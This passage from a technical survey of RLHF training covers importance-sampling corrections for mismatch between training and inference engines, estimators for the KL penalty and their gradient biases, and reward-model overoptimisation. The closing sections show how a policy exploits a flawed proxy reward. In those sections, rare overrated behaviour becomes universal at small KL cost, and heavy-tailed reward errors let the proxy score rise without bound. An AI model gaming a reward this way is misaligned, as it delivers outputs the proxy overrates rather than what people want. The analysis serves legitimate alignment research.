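The calibrated method scored highest on all three models, but its lead over the next-best method in the table was 0.4 to 0.8 points, about the size of the variation between runs. The tests of the design are more convincing, and they show that the choice of which tokens lose weight can determine whether training works at all. A fixed limit of 1.13, which truncated about as many tokens as the calibrated method, reduced the Qwen1.5 average to 8.88. Raising very small weights as well as lowering large ones reduced it to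 6.01.

### Higher precision and smaller steps

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that removing the mismatch is better than correcting for it. Most developers train in BF16, a 16-bit number format with a huge range but coarse steps. The next number above 1 is 1.0078. FP16 also uses 16 bits but covers a smaller range in finer steps, so the next number above 1 is 1.00098. Switching the training and inference engines to FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

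To test the effect on training, Qi and colleagues selected 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should eventually reach nearly 100% on these. In BF16, plain GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another before collapsing. Adding token-level truncation raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but did not prevent the collapse. Masking whole responses kept training stable, but the model learned slowly and reached 95%. In FP16, a simple policy gradient with an unmodified importance ratio reached 99%.

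Importance weights improve the training engine's policy, but users receive text from the inference engine. Higher precision also addresses this mismatch, which the weights can't fix. Qi and colleagues suggest that the mismatch explains why the best corrected BF16 run scored 34% on AIME 2024, compared with 39% in FP16.

FP16 barely helped in later experiments by Yu and colleagues, who point out that finer rounding doesn't guarantee that both engines select the same experts. However, Qi and colleagues found more stable training with FP16 on a mixture-of-experts model, so differences in expert selection cannot be the whole explanation.

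In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that higher precision did not prevent collapse in their runs either. The mismatch and the gradient noise grew together during training, and cutting the learning rate to a tenth suppressed the mismatch. Rounding error alone would not respond to the learning rate in this way, so they conclude that training moves the parameters into regions where small numerical differences have larger effects. They propose to start halving the learning rate when responses suddenly become longer, because their bound on the gradient error grows with the square of the length. When they compared importance-sampling corrections, only token-level truncation prevented a collapse, whereas in the tests by Qi and colleagues, the correction that prevented it was masking whole responses. No correction has yet proved reliable across models and setups.

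Ye and colleagues point out a drawback of limiting the two factors separately. Suppose a token with a positive advantage has an update ratio of 1.3 and a mismatch ratio of 0.8. The full ratio is their product, 1.04, which is close to on-policy, but PPO drops the token because 1.3 is above its limit of 1.2. When they used only the full ratio in a long run, its extreme values eventually exploded. Adding small learned noise inside the network during updates worked better, because it makes the policy less sensitive to the differences these ratios measure. On Qwen3-4B, this method averaged 67.5% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 66.2% for GRPO and 65.3% for token-level masking.

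### Tokens or whole responses

Token ratios only partly correct for the mismatch between the two distributions. Suppose again that A is "Yes" and that B and C begin with "No". The samples come from the reference model, and the current policy is π*. When the sample is C, "No" has a ratio of 0.821/0.5 = 1.642 and the second token has a ratio of 0.644/0.4 = 1.611. The correct weight for the whole response is their product, 2.645.

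GRPO instead weights each token's gradient by that token's own ratio. The second token's ratio corrects the balance between B and C after "No", but "No" still begins only half the samples, while the current policy would produce it 82% of the time. The first token's ratio corrects how often "No" occurs, but the rewards that follow it still average 1.4, as under the old policy, rather than the 1.64 expected under the current one.

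Using the product removes this bias but creates enormous variance. If each token's ratio has an average square of 1.01 whatever came before it, the average square for a 1,000-token response is

1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000

Although an average square of 1.01 corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.1 around a mean of 1, it would take about 21,000 responses to get one effective sample. If the logarithms of the ratios are normally distributed, half of all responses have a weight below 0.007, and a few have weights large enough to bring the average up to 1. A typical batch will probably contain none of those few.

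GSPO, the method of Zheng and colleagues, is a compromise. It takes the product's geometric mean:

s(y) = [π(y) / π_old(y)]^(1/T)

where T is the number of tokens. Every token in the response then gets the same weight, and clipping keeps or drops the response as a whole. Zheng and colleagues argue that the unit of correction should match the unit of reward, which is the response. They also object that GRPO has only one sample from each next-token distribution, so its ratios add noise without correcting anything. That objection is weak, because importance sampling can average over many different prefixes. The missing correction for the prefix is a better reason to doubt token ratios.

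But the geometric mean is not a true importance ratio either. For C it would be √2.645 = 1.626. Zheng and colleagues clip it at 0.9997 and 1.0004. These limits are less strict than they look, since they correspond to whole-response ratios of 0.74 and 1.49 for a 1,000-token response, and 0.05 and 55 for a 10,000-token response.

In the GSPO paper's experiments on Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSPO learned faster than GRPO even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. It also trained stably without Routing Replay, which GRPO needed. Routing Replay makes the training engine reuse the experts selected by the old policy. The Qwen3 models released in 2025 were trained with GSPO.

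GSPO may work about as well without its importance weights. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed them while keeping the clipping, and the learning curves on the same model mostly overlapped. The clipping limits given above are so narrow that any ratio inside them is close to 1, so multiplying by it changes almost nothing. GSPO's results vary by model. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, it was second only to the calibrated method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 69.23%, but it left Qwen1.5-MoE no better than before training, at 28.90%. *HISPO* (2026) criticises GSPO for treating a long chain of reasoning as a single unit and proposes dividing the response into segments.

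DeepSeek combined the two levels to train its V3.2 model. As *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes, the method keeps GRPO's token ratios but drops a whole response if its advantage is negative and

(1/T) Σ_t log [π_old(y_t | y_<t) / π(y_t | y_<t)] > δ

The left side is a one-response estimate of the KL divergence per token from the old policy to the current one. Because π_old is the probability recorded by the inference engine, the test covers both stale data and engine mismatch. An average of 0.01 over 1,000 tokens means that the response is about 22,000 times less likely under the current policy than under the old one. DeepSeek reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes, and that mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it. The mask improved stability in some otherwise unstable runs.

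DeepSeek also made the training engine use the experts that the inference engine had selected. Top-p sampling gives some tokens zero probability during generation but not during training, so the ratios do not average 1, as with the truncated model at the start of this section. DeepSeek therefore recorded which tokens top-p sampling had kept at each step and applied the same restriction to the current policy.

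### When a KL penalty can replace the ratio

Cao and colleagues ask which off-policy updates leave the optimal policy alone once training has reached it. They consider updates of the form

E_{y∼μ}[ω(y) (R(y) − b) ∇log π(y)]

where ω(y) is any weight, b is a baseline for the prompt, and R(y) is the reward, less the KL penalty if there is one. They call an update consistent if it is zero at the optimum. This requirement is weaker than following the true policy gradient everywhere.

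Without a penalty, ω must be proportional to the whole-response ratio π*(y)/μ(y) for every response in the data whose reward differs from the baseline. A token ratio or a geometric mean is not enough in general. With a penalty, the ratio can also be omitted, as long as the baseline at the optimum equals β log Z.

The reason is the identity behind DPO, r(y) = β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. At the optimum, the KL penalty subtracts the first term on the right, leaving every response with the same penalised reward, β log Z. In the example, this is 1.027 for all three responses: A has a reward of 0 plus a bonus of 1.027 for having become rarer, B has 1 + 0.027, and C has 2 − 0.973. The average over any batch is also 1.027, so subtracting it makes every advantage zero, whichever policy produced the samples. Without the penalty, the optimal policy always answers C, but a batch containing all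 three responses still has rewards of 0, 1 and 2, so no single baseline can make every advantage zero.

Before the policy reaches the optimum, this update can point in a different direction from the policy gradient. When the samples come from the uniform distribution and the policy still equals the reference model, the update changes the three scores by −0.333, 0 and 0.333, whereas the on-policy gradient is −0.35, 0.09 and 0.26. Cao and colleagues show that the update is gradient descent, up to a constant factor, on the variance of the penalised reward R(y) over the data. This variance is zero when R(y) is equal for all samples in the data.

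Like GRPO, the update subtracts a group average, but GRPO also includes token ratios, divides by the standard deviation and usually adds the KL penalty as a separate term. A GRPO run with β = 0 and several updates per batch therefore meets neither condition. It can still work if new batches arrive before the policy has moved far.

The penalty does not help with responses that are missing from the data. If a batch contains A and B but not C, the update leaves C's probability undetermined, just as DPO does. To guarantee a good result from a finite dataset, Cao and colleagues have to assume all-policy coverage, meaning the data must cover the responses of every policy that training might choose, not just the best one. Under this assumption, the shortfall in the objective shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of prompts.

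Lowering the baseline by a small amount δ weakens the requirement, so the data only need to cover the policy that developers want to match or beat. This change adds δ to every advantage, which is equivalent to adding some supervised fine-tuning on the sampled responses and counteracts the policy's shift of probability to C. The optimum is then no longer exactly stationary, although the theory allows δ to shrink as the dataset grows.

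Both guarantees assume that the policy's own tokens fully determine the outcome. If a search engine or another tool returns random results, the penalised rewards at the optimum are equal only on average, so individual advantages do not vanish. An update without the ratio can then move the policy away from the optimum, even when the data cover every response.

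## Estimating the KL penalty from samples

There are too many possible responses to compute the penalty KL(π || π_ref) exactly, so training code estimates it from the responses it has generated. Most code uses one of three formulas from Schulman's blog post *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020). Schulman compared how well they estimate the value of KL, but training needs the gradient of the penalty, and a formula with the right average value can have the wrong gradient.

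### Three estimators

Draw a response y from the policy and let ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y). The estimators are

k1 = log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] = −log ρ

k2 = ½ (log ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

k1 is the plain log-ratio, which is right on average but negative for any response that is rarer under the policy than under the reference model. k3 adds ρ − 1 to k1. Like any importance ratio, ρ averages 1 over the policy's samples, so this doesn't change the average. It does make every value non-negative, because log ρ is at most ρ − 1, and it usually reduces the noise, because ρ − 1 is large when k1 is low. k2 is never negative either, but its average is close to the KL divergence only when the two models are close.

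Suppose the policy has reached the tilted distribution π* for the three answers:

| Answer | π* | ρ | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.179 | 2.793 | −1.027 | 0.528 | 0.766 |
| B | 0.292 | 1.028 | −0.027 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| C | 0.529 | 0.378 | 0.973 | 0.473 | 0.351 |
| Average | | | 0.323 | 0.345 | 0.323 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

The true divergence is 0.323 nats. k1 and k3 are both right on average, but k1 needs about nine times as many samples as k3 for the same precision. k2 is 7% too high on average.

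Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. The bias of k2 was 0.2% in that case and 25% when the true KL was 0.5. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, object that k3 can fail badly when the policy rarely gives responses that are common under the reference model. Suppose the policy gives C a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest between A and B in the ratio 5 to 3. The true KL is 0.217 nats. k3 is 0.023 for A and B but 194 for C, so its standard deviation is 6.1, compared with 0.17 for k1. In 90% of batches of 100 draws, C never appears, and the k3 estimate is about a tenth of the true value.

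### Two parts of the gradient

Let k be any of these estimators. Its average is Σ π(y) k(y), and both π and k depend on the policy's parameters, so the product rule gives

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π]

The estimate term, E[∇k], measures how k changes for responses already drawn. Code that adds βk to the loss and differentiates it computes only this term, because it treats the sampled responses as fixed. The sampling term, E[k ∇log π], measures the effect of changing how often the policy gives each response. Code that subtracts βk from the reward computes only this term, because policy-gradient methods treat rewards as fixed numbers. Each approach therefore gives the correct gradient only if the term it omits is zero.

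At π*, the average gradients with respect to the scores of the three answers are:

| Estimator and placement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient of KL(π \|\| π_ref) | −0.242 | −0.102 | 0.344 |
| k1 in the reward | −0.242 | −0.102 | 0.344 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | −0.242 | −0.102 | 0.344 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.079 | −0.094 | 0.015 |
| k3 in the loss | −0.321 | −0.008 | 0.329 |

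Training moves each score against the penalty's gradient, so a correct penalty raises the scores of A and B and lowers the score of C. At π* with β = 1, these changes exactly cancel the effect of the reward.

With k1 in the loss, the reference model disappears from the gradient because its log-probability does not depend on the policy's parameters. This leaves ∇k1 = ∇log π, which averages to zero over the policy's samples, so the penalty only adds noise. Tang and Munos (2025, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*) tried to minimise the KL divergence this way in a simulation with 100 possible outputs, and it rose instead. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with k1 in the loss and β = 0.5, the results were almost indistinguishable from training without a penalty.

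The estimate term of k1 is zero, so its sampling term is the whole gradient, and putting k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient. k2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence, but it gives the correct gradient when used in the loss, because differentiating it gives log(π/π_ref) ∇log π, the same update for each response as k1 in the reward.

GRPO puts k3 in the loss. The logarithm in k3 contributes nothing on average, for the same reason as with k1, which leaves

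−E_{y∼π}[ρ ∇log π(y)] = −E_{y∼π_ref}[∇log π(y)] = ∇KL(π_ref || π)

This is the gradient for maximum likelihood training on the reference model's responses, and it equals the policy's probabilities minus the reference model's. The code therefore reduces a forward KL, although it reports a reverse KL. The whole effect comes from the ρ − 1 term, which Schulman added only to reduce noise. Tang and Munos show that multiplying this term by any number λ leaves the estimator's average value unchanged but multiplies its average gradient by λ, so removing the term (λ = 0) would remove the penalty.

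Using k3 in the loss also changes the optimal policy from π* to the optimum for the reversed penalty, which is (0.212, 0.222, 0.566) in the example. Tang and Munos confirmed in their simulation that training converged to the reversed penalty's optimum.

The updates differ more for single responses than on average. The factor multiplying ∇log π is log(π/π_ref) for the correct gradient and 1 − ρ for k3 in the loss. If a response is 100 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, these factors are 4.6 and 0.99, so k3 only weakly resists further increases in its probability. If the response is 100 times less likely under the policy, they are −4.6 and −99, and one such sample can dominate the batch's gradient.

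Putting k3 in the reward can push the policy further from the reference model, because k3 penalises a response whether it has become more or less likely than under that model. In the example, A's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.179, and the large penalty on A lowers it further. C's penalised reward is at least 1.19 whenever its probability is at least 0.2, while A's is never above 0 and B's is never above 1. Training that starts from the reference model would therefore end with the policy always answering C.

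### One token or the whole response

Most implementations apply an estimator to each token and add up the results. This gives the correct value for the whole response, but a penalty in the loss then misses part of the gradient, even if the gradient at each token is correct. A token also determines which prefixes come later, and so how much divergence they will add. Let d_t be the log-ratio of token t under the policy and the reference model. The two gradients are

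Token-level: E[Σ_t d_t ∇log π(y_t | y_<t)]

Whole-response: E[Σ_t (d_t + d_{t+1} + … + d_T) ∇log π(y_t | y_<t)]

Earlier tokens drop out of the second sum because token t can't affect them.

Suppose again that A is "Yes" and that B and C begin with "No". At π*, the token-level gradient for the score of "No" is 0.224, and the whole-response gradient is 0.242. The token-level gradient is 0.018 smaller because it omits the effect of choosing "No" on the divergence at the second token, which occurs only after "No". The difference is small here, but in a long response an early token can affect thousands of later ones.

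Squaring each token's log-ratio in k2 gives the token-level gradient, while squaring the log-ratio of the whole response gives the whole-response gradient. GRPO uses token-level k3 in the loss, which reduces the forward KL at each token. But the prefixes are sampled from the policy, so its gradient is not that of the whole-response KL, either forward or reverse.

When k3 is computed with whole-response ratios, ρ is a product of many token ratios and can be enormous. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared estimators on language models that refine a whole response instead of writing it from left to right. Using k3 in the loss caused gradient spikes, while training with k2 was stable.

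These distinctions matter most when the policy is far from the reference model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001. Token-level k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave about the same reward at each KL value, probably because the policy stayed close enough to the reference model for the two directions of the KL divergence to be nearly equal. They then trained the same model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. Token-level k3 in the loss hardly reduced the KL divergence, a correct token-level gradient did reduce it, and a whole-response gradient reduced it faster.

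### Stable and unstable combinations

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both positions by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark. They used RLOO with five responses per prompt and set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. The reference model was the starting model, and the samples always came from the current policy.

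| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 but not at 1. The choice of β matters even though the penalty's gradient is zero on average, because the noise grows with β.

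A biased gradient doesn't always destabilise training, since training is stable with k3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because k3 in the loss still minimises a real divergence at each token, which is zero when the policy equals the reference model. k3 in the reward does not consistently pull the policy back towards the reference model.

Between the two stable settings, k1 in the reward scored higher on every evaluation. Shah and colleagues used two mathematics tests as in-domain tasks, and college physics, chemistry and biology questions as out-of-domain tasks. The table gives the average relative improvement of k1 in the reward over k3 in the loss, with β = 0.05 for Qwen:

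| Model | In domain | Out of domain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

Removing the bias may not explain all of these gains. The same β can restrain the policy by different amounts under the two settings, and raising β lowered the scores in both. The policy trained with k3 in the loss also had a lower forward KL from the reference model. Comparing the two settings at equal KL, as Tang and Munos did for training reward, would separate the effect of the gradient from that of the penalty's strength.

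Another experiment supports the bias explanation. Putting k3 in both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the gradient, and in the example the two k3 rows add up to the true gradient. With Qwen at β = 0.1, this combination did best on the out-of-domain tasks, while k1 in only the reward did best on mathematics. All three settings with a correct gradient, including k1 in both places, beat k3 in only the loss.

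Shah and colleagues also tested asynchronous training, where responses come from older policies. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a number puzzle, with β = 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty, but the same two settings, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, each kept it stable. None of the settings has an unbiased gradient here, because the samples do not come from the current policy.

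### When the reward is normalised

k1 in the reward can fail with GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. Yao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models with the penalty inside the reward before this division, and all three runs collapsed. Shah and colleagues avoided the problem by using RLOO, which has no such division.

If every response in a group is correct, the penalised rewards differ only because of the KL term. Multiplying β by ten multiplies these differences and their standard deviation by ten, so the normalised advantages stay the same. In such a group, even a tiny penalty has the full effect of a normalised reward. The normalisation also gives every token in a response the same penalty, so the update no longer reflects which tokens diverged.

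Yao and colleagues instead compute the GRPO advantage from the reward alone, then subtract β times the sum of log-ratios from the current token to the end. This gives the whole-response gradient for the penalty and leaves the normalised reward unchanged. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, their method had a higher pass@16 on all six mathematics benchmarks than using k3 in the loss, including 63.9% against 51.3% on AIME24. On the 4-billion-parameter model, however, k3 in the loss was ahead on four of the six, including AIME24, by 46.5% to 41.1%.

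*EMA Policy Gradient* argues against whole-response penalties for long reasoning, because they penalise each token for all the divergence that follows it. In its tests on answering questions with a search engine, WARP, which uses a whole-response penalty, averaged 10.6%. GRPO with a token-level penalty averaged 31.2%, and 34.8% when the reference model was a moving average of the policy's recent parameters. WARP is a separate method, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. The whole-response gradient is correct for the stated objective, but its extra terms add noise that may outweigh the benefit in long responses.

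### Correcting k3

*DeepSeek-V3.2* fixes k3 in the loss by multiplying it by the token's importance ratio, w = π/π_old. This corrects for old samples, but it also helps with fresh ones. Although w is then 1, its gradient is ∇log π, so differentiating the product supplies the missing sampling term. The factor on ∇log π becomes

w [k3 + (1 − ρ)] = w log(π/π_ref)

The two ρ terms cancel, which removes the unbounded weights on tokens that have become rare. For the token that is 100 times less likely under the policy, the factor changes from −99 to −4.6 when w = 1. According to DeepSeek, the large weights cause noisy updates that degrade later samples and destabilise training.

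*EMA Policy Gradient* separates the two uses of w. Its K3++ multiplies k3 by a ratio that always equals 1 but has gradient ∇log π, and applies any correction for old samples as a separate fixed weight. Its simpler K4 multiplies a fixed copy of k1 by the same ratio. For a fresh sample, k2, K3++ and K4 in the loss all give the same update at each token, log(π/π_ref) ∇log π. Only their values differ, so k3's advantage in measuring KL doesn't make its corrected gradient less noisy.

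The paper also gives K5, which has the correct value and gradient for the forward KL at each token.

### Summing over the vocabulary

At each sampled prefix, the code can compute the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. Amini and colleagues use these divergences to estimate the KL penalty and its gradient without bias. In the "Yes" and "No" example, the estimate is 0.223 for A and 0.345 for B or C. Its average is 0.323, and its standard deviation is 0.05, compared with 0.77 for k1 and 0.26 for k3.

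Computing the exact sum over the vocabulary takes a lot of memory. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, storing the 16-bit scores for one 10,000-token response takes 3 gigabytes per model. *EMA Policy Gradient* therefore computes the sum exactly for the k most likely tokens and samples one other token to estimate the rest. It also includes a correction because the total probability of the top tokens changes during training.

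In the search experiments, top-k forward KL averaged 42.3%, and k3 averaged 34.8% with the same moving reference model. With k = 32, leaving out the sampled token hardly changed the result. Top-k reverse KL, the direction in the usual objective, averaged only 36.4%, but it reached 42.5% with an extra term that moves probability from the top tokens to the others. Most of the improvement over k3 therefore came from lower noise and keeping the policy's entropy up, not from following the original objective more closely.

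### When the two models are nearly equal

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are almost identical, and rounding errors can be larger than the KL divergence. If the log-ratio log ρ is 0.0001, k3 is the difference between two numbers near 0.0001 and should be about 5 × 10⁻⁹. But 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 1 are 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so rounding ρ can introduce an error 12 times as large as k3 and even make the computed value negative.

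Amos recommends computing k3 from a series when log ρ is small:

k3 = (log ρ)²/2 + (log ρ)³/6 + …

k1 and k2 have a different problem. The code normally rounds the two log-probabilities before subtracting them, which can erase a small difference. Amos reduces this error by working from the differences between the models' scores, although the method needs a fallback when the models are far apart because its exponentials can overflow. These errors are worse in the 16-bit formats common in training.

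Amos tested the arithmetic but not its effect on training. The reward's gradient may dominate early in training, but Adam, a standard optimiser, can amplify small errors. Amos cites a distillation experiment in which Adam moved a student model away from an initially identical teacher.

### Settings for the stated objective

To maximise J as defined for RLHF, developers can put k1 in the reward and use an advantage that only subtracts a baseline, as in RLOO. With fresh samples, adding half the squared log-ratio of the whole response to the loss gives the same gradient on average. Shah and colleagues list the settings for k1 in the reward in three widely used libraries:

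| Library | Settings |
|---|---|
| VeRL | `use_kl_in_reward=True`, `kl_penalty="kl"` |
| OpenRLHF | `kl_estimator="k1"`, without `use_kl_loss` |
| SkyRL | `kl_estimator_type="k1"`, `use_kl_in_reward=True` |

When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the penalty should instead be applied after the advantage calculation and include later tokens. Normalising the reward still gives a different objective from J, but the gradient of the penalty is correct.

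When each batch is used for several updates, the penalty also needs importance ratios. Liu and colleagues note that PPO applies its ratio automatically when the penalty is in the reward, while code with a separate KL loss usually omits it. k3 is often the better choice for a graph that only tracks KL during training, since its gradient does not matter there.

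## What a given amount of KL buys, and what it fails to protect

A reward model is a proxy for what people want, and it is most reliable on responses like those in its training data. As the policy moves towards responses that score highly, it also moves towards ones the reward model overrates. Past some point the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

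Suppose answer C contains a mistake that the reward model misses, so the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0. Training still uses the proxy rewards 0, 1 and 2. The optimum for each β is then:

| β | KL from π_ref (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.762 | 0.308 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 1.028 | 0.322 |
| 1 | 0.323 | 1.350 | 0.292 |
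| 0.5 | 0.915 | 1.764 | 0.163 |
| 0.1 | 1.609 | 2.000 | 0.000 |

A weak push helps because some of the probability it takes from A goes to B, but a stronger push moves nearly all the probability to C.

### The first measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's choices between pairs of responses. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

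With d = √KL(π || π_ref), two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

Best-of-n: d (a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how soon it starts to fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at four times the KL of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, reaching zero at 7.4 times the KL of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

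Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so they tolerated more optimisation. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Larger policies started with a higher gold reward and so gained less from training, but their gold reward peaked at almost the same KL as that of smaller policies.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL can't be used to compare how hard the two methods have optimised a reward. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting either the proxy reward or the gold reward it stands in for, and reinforcement learning may make more of these changes than best-of-n does.

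Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL, but its gold reward at that KL did not improve. The penalty only made training settle at a lower KL, much as early stopping would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty helps against overoptimisation only by limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point.

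Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in gold reward mainly to responses outside the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better within that data, but a policy can keep lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score always selects for a higher gold reward, though the gain is smaller than the proxy suggests.

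Fresh labels should therefore help. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal steps and train a new reward model on fresh labels before each step. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of b d log k. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail for large k because their formula does not hold at very small distances.

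### Why the gain grows with the square root

The maximum of the RLHF objective, β log Z, also limits how much reward a given KL can buy. For any policy within K nats of the reference model,

E_π[r] ≤ βK + β log Z

Suppose that rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then log Z = μ/β + σ²/(2β²), and so

E_π[r] − μ ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

This is true for every β, so we can pick the value that makes the right side smallest, which is σ/√(2K). Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and

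gain ≤ σ√(2K)

A KL divergence of two nats can raise mean reward by at most two standard deviations, and raising it by four takes at least eight nats. The tilted distribution reaches this limit exactly. This scaling is consistent with the proxy rewards that Gao and colleagues measured, which eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove the same bound for the true reward of a policy that learns only from comparisons. They then add a second limit, which depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward, and a fraction f of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one brings no gain on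 average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2fM responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only with the square root of a logarithm. Together, the two limits give

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2fM)})

If f = 1, the gain from 300,000 comparisons is at most 5.2 standard deviations, and ten times as many comparisons raise that limit only to 5.6. With 300,000 comparisons, the second limit is lower once K exceeds 13.3 nats. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

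The paper also shows that a policy can come within a constant factor of this bound. The construction compares every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses. For each prompt, the policy then uses best-of-n with n ≈ e^K, drawing n of the relevant responses at random and returning the highest-ranked one.

The theory explains why the gain levels off but not why it falls. The proxy in the construction is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons, so maximising it never lowers the true reward on average. The construction leaves out the systematic errors that real reward models make on unfamiliar responses.

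For their experiment, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. On 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses per prompt and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached for any n. They fitted a straight line to this peak as a function of four different quantities. For the smallest proxy, the share of the variation that each fit explained was:

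| Quantity | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. It only weakly distinguishes √log M from log M, because log M only rises from 6.4 to 12.6 over the whole range, where √log M is nearly linear in log M. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better, at 0.954 against 0.951, while √log M fitted the two larger proxies slightly better.

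Replacing best-of-n with the tilted distribution gave similar results. Aouad and colleagues approximated that distribution by reweighting the same 8,192 responses, so they have not yet tested the law on a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They also have not tested it with human preferences.

### Rare behaviour is cheap

A policy's KL divergence from the reference model depends on how much its probabilities have changed, whether or not the change is harmful. Suppose the reference model shows some behaviour with probability p. The closest policy that always shows the behaviour is the reference model conditioned on it. Conditioning makes each remaining response 1/p times as likely, so the KL divergence is log(1/p).

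A KL of 6.9 nats is enough to make a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand responses occur in every response, and 13.8 nats is enough for one that occurs once in a million. These totals are for the whole response, however long it is. Over 1,000 tokens, 6.9 nats averages 0.007 nats per token, which would be easy to miss on a graph of per-token KL. The 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for cheerful text would be enough to make a one-in-22,000 behaviour universal.

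Occasional bad behaviour costs even less. Raising the frequency from one in a thousand to one in ten takes only

0.1 log(0.1/0.001) + 0.9 log(0.9/0.999) = 0.37 nats

If the reward model overrates a behaviour by 1 and β = 0.1, the tilted distribution multiplies the behaviour's odds by e¹⁰. A behaviour that appeared in one in a thousand responses then appears in 96% of them. Gao and colleagues also note that small, well-targeted changes can substantially alter a policy while keeping the KL divergence small.

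### Errors with heavy tails

The square-root bound assumes that very high rewards are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the case where they are not, modeling the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

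Suppose a reward above t has probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. Raising their total probability to 1% increases the average reward by about 15 and uses only 0.15 nats of KL. If the reward were normally distributed, 0.15 nats could raise the average by at most 0.55 standard deviations. The policy can get the same gain of 15 with only 0.0003 nats by giving rewards above a million a total probability of one in 100,000. For the same final probability, a rarer response requires more KL, but the KL grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, while the reward grows much faster. Here Z is infinite for every β, so the tilted distribution does not exist and the objective has no maximum.

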